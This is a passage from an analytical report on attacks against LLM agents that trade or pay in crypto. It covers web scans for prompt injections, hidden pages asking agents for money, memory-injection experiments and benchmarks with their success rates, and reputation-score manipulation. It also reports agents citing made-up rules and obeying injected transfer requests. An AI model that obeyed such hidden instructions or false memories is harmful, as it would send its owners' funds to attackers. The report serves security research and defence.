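Reported thefts include only the attacks that somebody noticed. Text written to mislead agents is easier to count because it has to stay where agents can read it, and researchers can search public web pages and blockchain records for it. These counts do not show how many agents acted on the text or whether those agents had any money to lose.

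### Scans of the public web

Google searched for prompt injections in Common Crawl, an archive that saves 2–3 billion web pages a month, and published its findings in April 2026. Software first picked out pages with typical phrases, such as commands to ignore earlier instructions. Google then used its Gemini model to classify each passage by purpose, and people checked the results. The later steps mattered because most of the phrase matches came from articles and research papers about prompt injection.

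Many of the real injections were harmless or commercial. Some website owners played pranks, such as changing the tone of an AI assistant's replies. Others wanted to add context to AI summaries, promote their business or keep AI systems away. Google also found attempts to steal data and delete files, but most looked like experiments or pranks by individuals and did not use the advanced methods that researchers had published.

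Injections that Google classed as malicious rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. The post does not give the number of injections, so the increase could be a small number of pages. Its list of aims does not include payment fraud. The archive also leaves out most social media, the channel used in the Grok and Bankrbot theft.

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched about half of the archive for October 2025 in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. Among 1.2 billion web addresses, they confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. These pages belonged to only 285 hosts. Further cases from two search engines for internet-connected servers brought the total to 15,387.

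The most common aim, in 8,894 cases, was to disrupt an AI system, usually by making it produce nonsense. Another 4,093 injections were meant to protect personal or copyrighted material, and 1,521 were meant to promote a product, source or person. Only 13 were meant to extract secrets, and the study has no category for payment fraud. The promotional injections are the most relevant to trading agents because they are meant to influence what an AI system recommends.

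Few of these texts can have been written to target agent wallets, because the whole sample predates the launch of Coinbase's Agentic Wallets, and 66% of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier already contained an injection then. The search could miss injections that are disguised, not in English, or shown only to selected AI visitors.

Khodayari and colleagues then tested whether the injections worked. They asked 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 of them, with each page in four formats. The models followed the injections in 81 of 5,200 trials, or 1.6%. The highest rate was 8%, for small models that received the page as plain text. Converting a page to plain text removes the formatting that would indicate which passages are invisible to human readers. The rates for some other formats were low partly because long pages often exceeded a model's input limit and produced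 no usable answer. In six trials, a model identified the injection but still followed it.

Together, these rates suggest that an agent reading random pages would obey an injection about once in eight million pages. But agents do not read pages at random, and an attacker can design a page to appear in their searches.

### Pages that ask agents for money

*Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 report by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes 12 cases of web pages containing prompt injections and 22 techniques for hiding or wording the injected text. In four of the cases, attackers tried to make an agent spend money by buying a software subscription, making a donation, buying running shoes or sending $5,000 through PayPal. In Unit 42's wider set of detections, the most common aims were irrelevant output (28.6%), destruction of data (14.2%) and getting past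 AI content checks (9.5%).

The most elaborate page advertised "military glasses" and contained 24 attempts to make an AI system approve the ad. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of such an attack working on a real ad-checking system.

A second collection is Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, an April 2026 post for the security company Forcepoint. Two of its ten cases were attempts to obtain payments, one through PayPal and one as a donation. The others had aims such as stealing access keys, deleting files, attracting visitors or making an AI system refuse to answer.

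Sewani argues that shared wording across websites points to organised tools. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* notes that neither Forcepoint's nor Google's team found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. Shared wording is also weak evidence of coordination. In Khodayari and colleagues' data, 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections, including many that only tried to deter scrapers, so people evidently copy these phrases from one another.

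*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, published by the security company Zscaler around the start of July 2026, describes clearer signs of a campaign. One operator had built a website that imitated the documentation for a package of reusable Python code. Hidden text presented a $3 licence as the normal way to fix an error. The site also accepted about 0.0012 ETH and gave anyone who paid in crypto a fake key. The operator's ten GitHub repositories linked to similar websites.

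One of those websites was the running-shoe page in Unit 42's collection, and the $5,000 PayPal request appears in both Unit 42's and Forcepoint's collections. Adding the companies' counts would therefore exaggerate the number of attacks. Without the duplicates, the payment requests in all three collections appear to come from about five sources.

The small price may be deliberate. In SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*, Amit Banker of Zscaler suggested that amounts of $1–5 avoid fraud alerts and stay within typical agent spending limits. A cap on each payment would not stop a $3 charge, but a list of approved recipients could. At $3 each, the operator would need more than 300 payments to collect $1,000, so the scheme depends on reaching many agents.

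The second campaign Zscaler described used a copy of DeBank, a popular website for tracking crypto holdings. The copy contained hidden instructions for AI systems to treat it as the official site, but no request for money. A fake crypto-tracking site is closer to a trading agent's work than a fake coding library is. An agent that followed the instructions might use the copy or recommend it to its owner.

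### Four of 26 models paid

Zscaler tested the fake library page on an agent that could browse the web and make payments. The agent ran in an isolated test environment with no real money and no spending limit. Zscaler ran it with 26 models, and the agent paid with four of them: Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, and Meta's Llama 3.2 90B Vision and Llama 3.3 70B.

The four models that paid were 15% of those tested. The test covers one page and gives one result per model, so it cannot show how often any of them would pay, or what share of agents would. The four models are also older than the leading models of late 2026. On the other hand, the agent's instructions did not mention payments, so these models paid while they were supposed to be helping with a coding problem.

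The fake DeBank site fooled fewer models, and it fooled none when they also saw the real site. GPT-5.4 accepted the fake site when it appeared with other web sources but without the official one, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it was the only source. An agent that already has a service's correct address is therefore much better protected than one that has to search for it.

### No confirmed victim

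No real agent is known to have paid in the Zscaler campaign. The operator's crypto wallet had received payments, but Zscaler found that they were larger than the website requested and may have come from earlier schemes. SC Media also reports the mismatch.

SecurityWeek's headline, *Prompt Injection Attacks Trick AI Agents Into Making Crypto Payments*, suggests real payments, but the article describes only those in the sandbox. OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), another AI-written entry in the organisation's incident monitor, states that the campaigns caused financial losses, but Zscaler's report contains no evidence of such losses. Zscaler may have contributed to the confusion by describing the sandbox results as "measurable real-world impact".

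The wallet's records cannot rule out that someone paid, because the website also accepted cards, and card payments leave no public record. Even a crypto payment of the right amount would not have shown that the victim was an agent, because the page displayed the same payment options to human visitors and a programmer could have paid by mistake. Confirming that an agent paid would require its logs or a report from its owner.

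### Token metadata as an open channel

Attackers can put hostile text in token metadata because anyone who creates a token can write its metadata without approval, and wallets and data services copy it to places where agents read it. The attacker does not have to attract the agent to a website, because the agent is already looking for new tokens.

Mao and colleagues list token names, contract descriptions and payment memos as places where an attacker could put instructions. They analyze possible threats and do not document an attack of this kind. The web scans covered web pages and servers rather than token records on blockchains, so how often token metadata contains injections is still unknown.

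The closest case with a known loss is the theft from the sandwich bot Jaredfromsubway, in which the names of fake tokens may have helped the attacker. But those names disguised the tokens rather than giving the bot instructions, and the bot is not known to have used a language model.

Injections in metadata could plausibly work, because models in Khodayari and colleagues' test followed injected instructions most often when they received plain text, and a token description usually reaches a model without the formatting of a web page. However, developers know which field a description comes from, so they can label it as untrusted, shorten it or leave it out. This is harder to do with a whole web page that the agent needs to read.

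Researchers could measure the problem by searching token metadata for phrases typical of hostile instructions and checking the matches by hand, as the web studies did. This would find instructions but not ordinary lies, such as a false claim that a security firm had audited the token. A single search could also miss later changes, since token descriptions are often stored outside the blockchain in files that their creators can edit.

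### Reputation scores in the ERC-8004 registry

ERC-8004 is a standard for public blockchain registries. An agent that cannot trust a stranger's self-description can use them to see what others have written about that stranger. An identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file describing its services, and a reputation registry stores ratings from other accounts. The standard also provides for independent checks of agents' work, but this part was not yet running on the main networks in May 2026.

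Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every registration and rating on three blockchains from the launch in January 2026 to 13 May. They found 173,473 registrations and 155,300 feedback records.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Share with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
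| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Share of reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of rated agents left without ratings after removing flagged feedback | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of submitting one rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Most registrations are placeholders. Among agents with a usable description, trading is the most common advertised purpose (67%), mainly because two template texts account for most descriptions on BNB Smart Chain.

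The registry prevents an agent's owner from rating the agent, but the owner can do so from a new wallet. Reviewers do not have to show that they used the agent. Between 98.7% and 100% of the feedback on each blockchain had neither proof of payment nor a link to a completed task. Some of it may still be genuine, since a reviewer may have used a free service or left out the evidence. On Base, however, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever sent the type of USDC transfer that x402 payments use.

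The scores are also easy to change. The registry's built-in summary is a plain average, and the limits on a rating's value are so wide that one extreme rating can move any average to almost any level. The most frequently rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and a single hostile rating could have reduced that average to zero. Limiting ratings to 0–100 would help only a little, because one additional top rating would still lift the median agent to 90 or above.

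The designers of ERC-8004 anticipated part of this criticism. In the specification, they warn against averaging everyone's ratings and expect users to choose which reviewers to count. Xiong and colleagues reply that the systems for judging reviewers do not yet exist. Filtering ratings by subject does not solve the problem either, because reviewers use different scales under the same label. For example, some ratings labelled "review" are out of 5 and others are out of 100.

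### Fake ratings and purchased ones

Xiong and colleagues looked for Sybil behaviour, in which one party poses as many, by tracing the account that first sent money to each reviewer's wallet. They flagged reviewers whose wallets shared a source. The largest groups also gave the same labels and scores to long lists of agents, which looks more like automation than independent opinion.

Wallets can share a source of money for innocent reasons, such as when a company funds its customers' wallets. Automated ratings can be honest too. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (Liu, 2026) examined the first 10,000 agents and found that one address had written 645 of their 980 feedback records. Nearly all of the 645 concerned whether an agent was running or could be trusted, and Liu interprets them as the output of a monitoring service. Such checks may be accurate, but an agent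 that responds to a test message is not necessarily honest or competent.

Among agents that also had other ratings, the flagged feedback raised the median score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain. If the aim had been to promote particular agents, scores would probably have risen on both chains. Some of the activity may instead have been meant to make the registry look busy or to earn rewards for using it, but the study does not establish a motive.

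Xiong and colleagues did not measure whether anyone bought ratings. An agent's identity is a token that its owner can sell, so someone could in principle buy an established agent along with its score. Liu recorded 1,961 transfers of early identities, but 83% happened within about a day and a half of the first registration. Few agents could have earned a valuable reputation by then, so most of these transfers were probably platforms handing out identities to users.

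### How a false score could cost a trading agent money

Suppose a trading agent needs a price forecast and its owner has told it to use only services rated above 90. It finds a service in the registry with a score of 95 and pays a few cents for a forecast. If the score is false, the payment is the smallest part of the risk. The agent may buy a token because of the forecast, or reveal its planned trade in the request. If it hires a service to trade on its behalf, it may also grant a token approval. The owner's rule is a weak part of a policy layer because it checks a score that a stranger can change for less than a cent on two of the three blockchains.

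Neither study documents a loss of this kind, and there may be little to steal at present. On Base, the median rated agent whose payments Xiong and colleagues could trace had received only $0.70 through x402, which they note is 259 times the cost of changing a score. Manipulation is therefore cheap, but the $0.70 is an agent's past earnings, not what an attacker could gain. A dishonest forecasting service could cause losses much larger than its fee.

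Xiong and colleagues recommend using median ratings instead of averages, limiting the influence of reviewers funded by the same source, and linking each rating to a verified payment or task. Payment records alone would be weak proof that a rating is genuine, because a dishonest reviewer could pay an agent it controls and get the money back, as in the circular x402 payments that Ling and colleagues found. Xiong and colleagues also suggest requiring a deposit that the reviewer loses if a rating proves false. This would be harder to get around, but somebody would have to decide which ratings are false.

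## Trading records of deployed agent fleets

A loss is evidence of predation only if fees and bad trades cannot explain it. The most detailed trading records come from DX Research Group (DXRG), which ran two fleets of agents in 2026 and wrote both of the main papers about them. Anyone can check the first fleet's trades on the blockchain, but DXRG has published only aggregate data on the second.

### A market reserved for agents

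*Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes DX Terminal Pro, a 21-day tournament that DXRG ran on the Base blockchain in February and March 2026. Users funded 3,505 vaults, smart contracts that held real ETH for an agent to trade. They could adjust five sliders, such as trade size and risk, and write a strategy in ordinary language, but could not choose trades themselves. Every agent used the same Qwen model. About every five minutes, the software gave the model the latest market data and required it to buy, sell or do nothing.

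The agents carried out about 300,000 on-chain actions and traded roughly $20 million in 12 memecoins launched for the event. Each swap cost 2.3%. At intervals, DXRG eliminated the token with the lowest market value, used the money in that token's pool to buy the leading token, and compensated the eliminated token's holders with some of the leading token.

DXRG (2026) announced that only AI agents could trade in these pools and that the last surviving token would open to the public on day 21. This shut out ordinary sandwich bots. The agents were also too slow to sandwich one another, since each could act only once every few minutes. Neither of DXRG's papers measures sandwich losses. The tournament is therefore no evidence that agents can avoid sandwich attacks in open pools, especially since users could set a slippage tolerance as high as 50%.

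DXRG's founder, Timothy Barton, said that "nobody can manipulate the market" (DXRG). That claim was too strong, because every user's strategy was public. The skills.sh platform guide, *DX Terminal Pro*, lists commands for looking up an agent's strategies, its trades and the reasons it gave for them. A user could have read other agents' strategies and told their own agent to buy before them. If that agent had profited at the others' expense, it would have been predation between LLM agents. DXRG does not report whether this happened, but researchers could look for it by comparing the published strategies with the times of the trades.

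### Safeguards and early failures

The tournament's policy layer let an agent submit swaps from its vault, but not withdraw funds, change its settings or call other contracts. Ordinary software rejected any trade that involved a token outside a fixed list, exceeded the user's size limit or broke the slippage limit. These rules would have stopped a transfer like the one Bankrbot made from Grok's wallet, and the fixed list kept out bait tokens.

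The agents were also shielded from most hostile text because their prompts contained market figures, their own recent decisions and their owners' instructions, but no news or social media posts. A token's name could still influence them, however. Barton and colleagues describe a separate test, MEMEbench, which replayed trading scenarios with the names switched. Across 18,560 model calls, the models bought tokens named after animals more often than others, even when their explanations cited only market data. Claude, GPT, Grok and Qwen models had similar biases. In an open market, a token's creator could exploit this bias without giving the agent any instruction or false information.

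Before the launch, DXRG revised the agents' prompt 24 times in about three weeks. In one set of tests, the agents cited nonexistent rules, such as "Hierarchy rule #2", in 57% of their decisions to sell. The share fell to 3% after the developers removed wording that sounded like law and told the model that its past decisions were not precedents.

Other failures came from how the model interpreted its instructions. When the developers moved a sentence about the 2.3% fee from the eighth paragraph to the first, the share of reasoning that mentioned the fee rose from 3% to 74%. Some agents gave fees so much weight that they stopped trading. Others treated the five-minute schedule as a market signal, which would make their trades easier to predict. In another test, a token's price crashed before its elimination and agents placed 4,938 sell orders in three hours, although holding the token for the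 compensation could have paid better. Someone who saw only the trades might have suspected manipulation.

The improvements only partly lasted. In their September 2026 follow-up, Barton and colleagues found fabricated reasons in 13.3% of trades at first and 6.1% three weeks later. The rate for decisions not to trade stayed between 41% and 54%. These figures can't be directly compared with the 3%, which covered only sales.

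### Agents that bought together

On 1 March, 1,544 of the 3,454 active vaults bought a token called FEET within one hour. At the peak, agents made 441 purchases in a minute. The agents could not communicate, but they all saw the same market data, and each purchase raised the price and trading volume that the next agents saw. Barton and colleagues think the agents' shared model and prompt probably amplified the effect, but they did not isolate a cause.

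Agents also sold together. In 3,878 episodes during the tournament, at least ten vaults sold the same token within ten minutes. In the largest episode, agents made 438 sales of a token called POOPCOIN, typically less than ten seconds apart. A trader who foresaw such a rush could have sold first and left the other sellers with a worse price.

Barton and colleagues also emphasise that the agents disagreed, reporting that 92.9% of trades took place in five-minute periods when agents were both buying and selling the same token. But a single trade in the opposite direction is enough for a period to count, and the fleet averaged about 50 actions every five minutes, so the figure is compatible with nearly all the agents buying at once.

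The similarity between vaults' holdings also rose from 0.30 to 0.47 during the tournament, on a scale where 1 means identical sets of tokens. Some of this increase was probably unavoidable, because the eliminations left agents with fewer tokens to choose from.

### Fees and losses to other agents

The median vault lost about half its money, and only 16.2% of vaults made a profit, according to the September follow-up. Yet users withdrew 4,589 of the 4,984 ETH they had deposited, or 92%. Users could have withdrawn this much if a minority of vaults made large gains, or if the owners of large vaults left much of their ETH untraded. The published figures do not show how much each contributed.

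Fees explain only a small part of the typical loss. At 2.3%, fees on $20 million of trading would be about $460,000, or about 3–6% of deposits for any ETH price between $1,500 and $3,000. This could account for much of the 8% that users did not withdraw, but not for the typical vault's loss of half its funds, unless it traded far more relative to its size than the fleet as a whole.

Most of the median vault's loss therefore probably came from falling prices. Since only agents could trade, the money a vault lost this way went largely to other vaults that had sold at better prices, or stayed in the pools. This was not necessarily predation, since an agent that profited from the crowd's behaviour by buying FEET early and selling during the rush may simply have been lucky.

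Users' instructions may also have mattered. Those who specified exit conditions or changes to settings made a profit 4.2 times as often as those who just asked their agent to outperform or pick winners. The comparison was observational, so users who wrote specific instructions may also have been better traders. Some users may even have wanted their agents to trade too much. MEXC's *DX Terminal Pro Review* (2026) reports that participants later received a share of up to 75 million tokens, weighted 80% by trading volume.

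### Losses that no predator could have caused

DXRG's second fleet traded perpetual futures, which are contracts that track an asset's price, never expire and let traders take positions larger than their deposits. The agents traded at prices from Hyperliquid, a crypto exchange. The follow-up covers June to August 2026, when about 91 to 117 agents were active at any one time. Most used simulated accounts of $10,000, and a small number traded real money in positions of $14 to $2,000.

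DXRG recalculated all the results at a single fee rate, which put the fleet's loss between 8 June and 26 July at $217,000. Fees caused about a third of that loss. Without them, the fleet would still have lost $148,000 on its trades.

Simulated orders never reach the market, so nobody can sandwich them or trade ahead of them. A simulated agent could still have reacted to a price that someone had manipulated to deceive other traders, but nobody could have profited from its response. The fleet is therefore the best available evidence that agents can lose heavily without anyone exploiting them. Real trading would probably have cost more, because the simulation filled every order at the current price without slippage and left out some of the exchange's charges.

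Excessive risk caused much of the damage. Barton and colleagues divided 6,400 closed positions into six groups by recent market volatility. The median leverage was 5.0 in every group, so the typical position was five times the money backing it, and a price move of about 20% against it would wipe that money out. Volatility was almost six times as high in the most volatile group as in the calmest, and the share of positions liquidated, or closed by force by the simulated exchange, rose from 0.7% in the calmest group to 4.3% in the most volatile. Only 205 positions were liquidated, but they accounted for 74% of all the money lost on losing trades.

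The developers asked agents to calculate how far the price could move before liquidation, but this did not help. Agents that did the calculation chose the same position sizes as before, and 5.8% of their positions were liquidated, compared with 1.2% of other positions, perhaps because agents stated the figure when planning an aggressive trade. One agent opened 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy its owner had deleted, and was still citing it three weeks later. An outdated memory can therefore misdirect an agent even when nobody has tampered with it.

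The agents also often failed to keep their gains. In 43.2% of positions, the price moved at least 3% in the agent's favour within 24 hours, but about half of these positions still closed at a loss. Prices that move at random will also often move 3% in a trader's favour and then reverse, so this doesn't necessarily mean the agents missed an opportunity. Automatic exits at a 2% loss or a 4% gain would have improved the average result per position by 0.39 percentage points, mostly by preventing liquidations, but none of the 16 exit rules that Barton and colleagues tested would have made the fleet profitable.

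Better exits were not enough because the agents could not predict whether prices would rise or fall. They entered markets that had risen by more than 0.75% in the previous hour about two and a half times as often as they would have by chance, and on average these rises did not continue. A more expensive model might not help either. When three leading models made decisions in 416 recorded situations, the differences in decision quality were too small to distinguish from noise, although Claude Fable 5 cost about 25 times as much to run as the Qwen model.

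Human traders on Hyperliquid did better than the agents over the same days. In a four-day period in August, the agents made money on 41% of completed trades, compared with 50% for a sample of retail traders. Over the week, 15% of active agents and 53% of active retail accounts were in profit. The retail sample came from the exchange's leaderboard, which may underrepresent people who lost everything and left.

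These losses reflect badly on DXRG's own product, so the company has no obvious reason to exaggerate them. It also retracted three earlier findings, two of which had identified profitable groups of agents. Its main conclusion, that the software around a model matters more than the model, deserves more caution because DXRG builds that software.

A rival company reports a better record. In *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions*, Naja, Odtallah and colleagues (2026) analysed four agents that their company, Hygentra AI, ran from February to August 2026. The agents closed 2,627 positions, 82% of them simulated, and gained an average of 0.05% per trade after fees. An extra cost of 0.05% per trade, whether from slippage or a predatory trader, would have erased this gain. The agent that made 57% of the trades lost money. From 13 to 25 August, a configuration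 error switched off the software that closed positions at their planned limits.

### Losses on agents' tokens

The largest loss in this literature is the combined $191.7 million that Yu and colleagues calculated for holders of tokens issued by AI agent projects. This loss did not come from the agents' trades. The tokens trade separately from whatever the agent buys and sells, and their prices depend mainly on how many people want to own them, so a holder can lose money while the agent makes a profit.

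Many of the agents may not have traded at all. Yu and colleagues examined ten prominent projects from late 2024 to late 2025 and found that only three actively traded pooled funds. Two put money into passive investments, such as lending, and five gave advice or simulated trades. The researchers chose the projects to cover different strategies, so the proportions do not describe the whole market, but developers they interviewed gave a similar account. The team behind the ElizaOS framework said that "LLMs cannot trade well" without human insight.

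The study compared the gains and losses of the agents' treasuries, the funds managed by 11 projects on Solana, with those of 925,323 wallets that held the projects' tokens. By February 2026, the treasuries had gained $34.3 million, while the wallets had lost $191.7 million. The pattern was reversed for Truth Terminal, an AI agent that posts on social media. Holders of the token linked to it gained $24.1 million, while its treasury lost money.

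Holders of Aiccelerate DAO's token lost about $166 million, or 86% of holders' losses across the eleven projects. The average loss among the 9,982 holders was $16,614, and a single wallet lost $56.7 million. Holders in the other ten projects lost about $26 million combined, an average of less than $30 per wallet.

The method also makes some losses look larger than they were. Yu and colleagues inferred trades from daily changes in each wallet's balance, so a wallet that received free tokens appears to have bought them at that day's price. If the price then fell, the wallet shows a loss even though its owner paid nothing.

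The treasuries' gains are uncertain for a similar reason. Yu and colleagues describe them as paper gains, but their calculation includes past sales and counts any tokens that left a treasury as sold at the market price. Eliza's treasury had one of the strongest results, yet the study lists only about $139,000 under its management in November 2025, so most of its gain could not still have been in unsold tokens by then.

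None of these figures measures predation on agents. Yu and colleagues mention MEV as a cost of trading on blockchains but do not estimate how much the treasuries lost to it. They interpret their results, which are unflattering to the industry, as signs of an immature market rather than a flawed idea. That interpretation is also the more convenient one for investors in the industry. Two of the three researchers worked at Pantera Capital, a crypto investment firm, and the third at Ava Labs, a blockchain company.

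### Models that traded in public

Alpha Arena tested leading language models under conditions that should have made them easy to exploit. *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* describes how the organiser, the AI research lab Nof1, gave six models $10,000 each to trade on Hyperliquid without human intervention. The first season began on 18 October 2025 and lasted just over two weeks. Anyone could follow the models' wallets, and Nof1's website showed their 80 most recent trades, according to Blockworks' *ai trades on hyperliquid*.

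The table compares the models' results after about two and a half days, as Blockworks reported them, with the final results from Benzinga's *ChatGPT Lost 63% Trying To Trade Crypto*.

| Model | After about 2.5 days | Final result |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | +7% | +22% |
| DeepSeek | +36% | +5% |
| Claude Sonnet | +23% | −31% |
| Grok 4 | +31% | −45% |
| Gemini | −33% | −57% |
| GPT-5 | −28% | −63% |

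Together, the models lost $16,829 of their $60,000. Nof1 attributed much of the early losses to trading costs, because the models traded too often and fees consumed their small gains. Gemini made 238 trades, while Claude made 38. Nof1's founder told ForkLog that the models received only numerical price data, which made the contest harder because language models handle such data poorly.

The ranking is probably weak evidence of skill. Grok went from a 31% gain to a 45% loss within two weeks, and each model had only one account. Bitcoin Magazine's *Alpha Arena Reveals AI Trading Flaws* argued during the contest that the results might be indistinguishable from chance. HKU Business School's *Who Is the Best AI FX Trader?* reported a later six-week test of currency trading in which Qwen again did well, but DeepSeek was among the models with substantial losses.

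No published account appears to show anyone profiting at the models' expense. This is weak evidence that nobody did, because a trader who had found a way to exploit them would have had no reason to announce it. But there was little to gain. Each model controlled only $10,000, and its orders were probably too small to move prices much on a large exchange. Copying the models' trades would have been easy but probably unprofitable, since most of the models lost money. A trader could have bet against the models, but any profit would have come from whoever took the other side of those bets, not necessarily from the models. Fábrega and colleagues proved that a transparent shared algorithm loses profit to arbitrage, but their theorem applies poorly to accounts with so little profit to take.

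## Experiments with injected instructions and false memories

The agents in DXRG's tournament and in Alpha Arena saw almost no text written by strangers, so their records contain little evidence of how agents respond to hostile instructions. Researchers have tested this directly by placing hostile text where an agent will read it and checking what the agent does. Most report an attack success rate, the share of trials in which the attack changed the agent's action. Definitions of success vary between studies, so their rates are rarely comparable.

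### A false memory in ElizaOS

In *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025) connected an ElizaOS agent to an X account and gave it an Ethereum wallet. The agent sent 0.001 ETH when asked to in a reply on X, first on a test network and then on the real one, where the loss was about $2. The researchers then labelled outside text as data and told the model not to treat it as instructions, which stopped this attack.

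The label did not stop an attack through the agent's memory. ElizaOS kept conversations from all users and platforms in one database and later returned parts of them to the model. The researchers planted a false entry through a conversation on Discord. When a different user asked the agent on X to transfer ETH on a test network, the agent sent it to the attacker's address. In another test, the researchers edited an agent's database directly, with the same result. That attack is harder because the attacker first needs access to the database.

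Injected text on a web page affects a model only while the page is in its input. Once software saves the text to memory, the text can return during later tasks, even after the original is deleted. It then appears as part of the agent's own history, which the model has more reason to trust than a stranger's post. In *When Malicious Instructions Persist (2026)*, for example, an agent reads a document to answer a question and stores a rule hidden in it, which takes effect later when the user asks for something unrelated.

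Even accurate memories can weaken a defence. When the owner had recently made a genuine transfer, Patlan and colleagues' agent accepted a stranger's request for another, despite the warning in its prompt. The request resembled the earlier transfer, and ElizaOS had no separate way to check whether the owner wanted it.

A memory attack succeeds only if the agent stores the false entry in one session and the entry influences the agent in a later one. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory (2026)* measures these two steps separately. ElizaOS saved whole conversations automatically, so the first step was easy. Other agents choose what to remember, which gives the model a chance to reject the entry.

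### CrAIBench

To measure these attacks on a larger scale, Patlan and colleagues built CrAIBench, a set of simulated crypto tasks. The main part has 135 tasks that take several steps, and 564 attacks on them:

| Type of task | Tasks | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Basic blockchain operations, such as transfers | 25 | 50 |
| Trading | 78 | 390 |
| Voting in token holders' organisations and managing digital collectibles | 32 | 124 |

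The researchers tested GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. More capable models resisted both attacks better, but the improvement was much larger for prompt injection. Its success rate fell to nearly zero on Claude Sonnet 3.7, while memory injection still succeeded in 55.1% of cases against the most advanced model.

CrAIBench put the false entries straight into the agent's memory, so the 55.1% measures how often an agent acted on a false memory it already had, not the chance that an outsider could carry out the whole attack. The wording, however, favoured prompt injection, which used the most persuasive phrasing from earlier research, while a neutral phrase introduced the false memories.

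Two changes to the agents' standing instructions greatly reduced prompt injection. One reminded the agent not to follow harmful instructions in retrieved material, and the other told it to get the user's confirmation before any financial transaction. Neither worked reliably against subtle false memories. An instruction to ask for confirmation, like Freysa's rule against transfers, is text that a model can ignore.

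Additional training worked better than security instructions alone, which stopped only about 30% of attacks. The researchers trained a small Qwen model on 2,199 blockchain requests with examples of memory injection, along with 3,000 ordinary tasks. In a separate test with 31 one-step tasks and 121 attacks, the attack success rate fell from 85.1% to 1.7%. But the test used the same kind of attack as the training, so the model might do worse against an unfamiliar kind.

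### Tests on newer models

All four main models in CrAIBench are now obsolete. *LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) tested five models from early 2026 in OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent. The agent had working email, chat and web access and a real Solana wallet with a small balance. The 169 attacks had five goals, including an unauthorised crypto transfer. The table shows success rates by where the agent encountered the injected text, with the number of cases in brackets.

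| Model | Group chat (15) | Email (50) | Local files (50) | Web page (50) | All cases (169) | All except group chat (154) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 10.7% | 1.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 100% | 6% | 12% | 0% | 16.6% | 8.4% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 100% | 20% | 34% | 0% | 27.2% | 20.1% |
| GLM-5 | 100% | 6% | 50% | 0% | 27.8% | 20.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 12% | 30% | 20% | 29.6% | 22.7% |

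The totals also include four cases with links to code repositories. Two of these cases succeeded against Claude, and all four succeeded against the other models.

The researchers tried each goal once in group chats on each of three apps, and all five models sent the crypto every time. This was mainly due to a fault in OpenClaw, which passed messages from anyone in the group to the model in the same form as the owner's orders. The model therefore had little chance of telling them apart. Bankrbot made a similar mistake when it treated Grok's reply as an order from the wallet's owner. Changing the software could fix this problem, but using a better model might not.

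In their main results, Zhao and colleagues do not report crypto transfers separately for the other channels. They also ran each case only once per model, so small differences between models may be due to chance.

Memory injection still works on newer models when the attacker is well prepared. In *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) sent email assistants a single hostile message. They counted a success only if the agent stored the false memory, did not tell the user, and acted on it in a later session. The attack succeeded in 49 of 56 cases (87.5%) on OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, and in 40 of 56 (71.4%) on Anthropic's agent software with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Unlike the CrAIBench figure, these rates cover both storing the false memory and acting on it. However, the researchers had trained a program to write the emails, and the agents managed inboxes rather than wallets.

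### Twenty episodes with a crypto wallet

Ghosh (2026), in *Proof-Gated Signing*, tested more recent models on wallet tasks. The main subject of the paper is a guard that checks transactions before signing them, but it also reports 20 episodes in which a model operated a wallet. Claude Opus 5.5 and a Claude Haiku model each attempted the same ten tasks once. Six of the tasks contained injected text:

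| Attack | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice with a false payment address | Ignored it | Ignored it |
| Promotion of a fake liquidity pool | Ignored it | Ignored it |
| False fee in a price quote | Traded without paying the fee | Declined the whole task |
| Fake token giveaway | Declined | Tried to follow it, but a safety filter intervened |
| Request to hand over ownership of a contract | Declined | Tried to follow it, but a safety filter intervened |
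| Fake bridge in documentation | Proposed the deposit | Proposed the deposit |

Opus resisted five of the six attacks, and Haiku resisted three. The two attempts that the filter stopped are less certain because they come from Haiku's own account.

The fake bridge succeeded because nothing about the request was suspicious. A genuine bridge also takes a deposit on one blockchain before it pays out on another, and users normally learn how to make the deposit from its documentation. The agent had to judge whether the contract was genuine, which it could not do from the text alone. This attack is close to a bait contract, and a model that ignored every suspicious command could still fall for it, but the guard refused the deposit.

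These results are too few to estimate a success rate, because each model faced each attack only once, as in Zscaler's test of 26 models. Ghosh also told the agents, truthfully, that the blockchain was a local research testbed, which Ghosh says may have made them more careful than in real use. It could also have made them less careful, since they had no real money to protect.

### Agents that shop and pay

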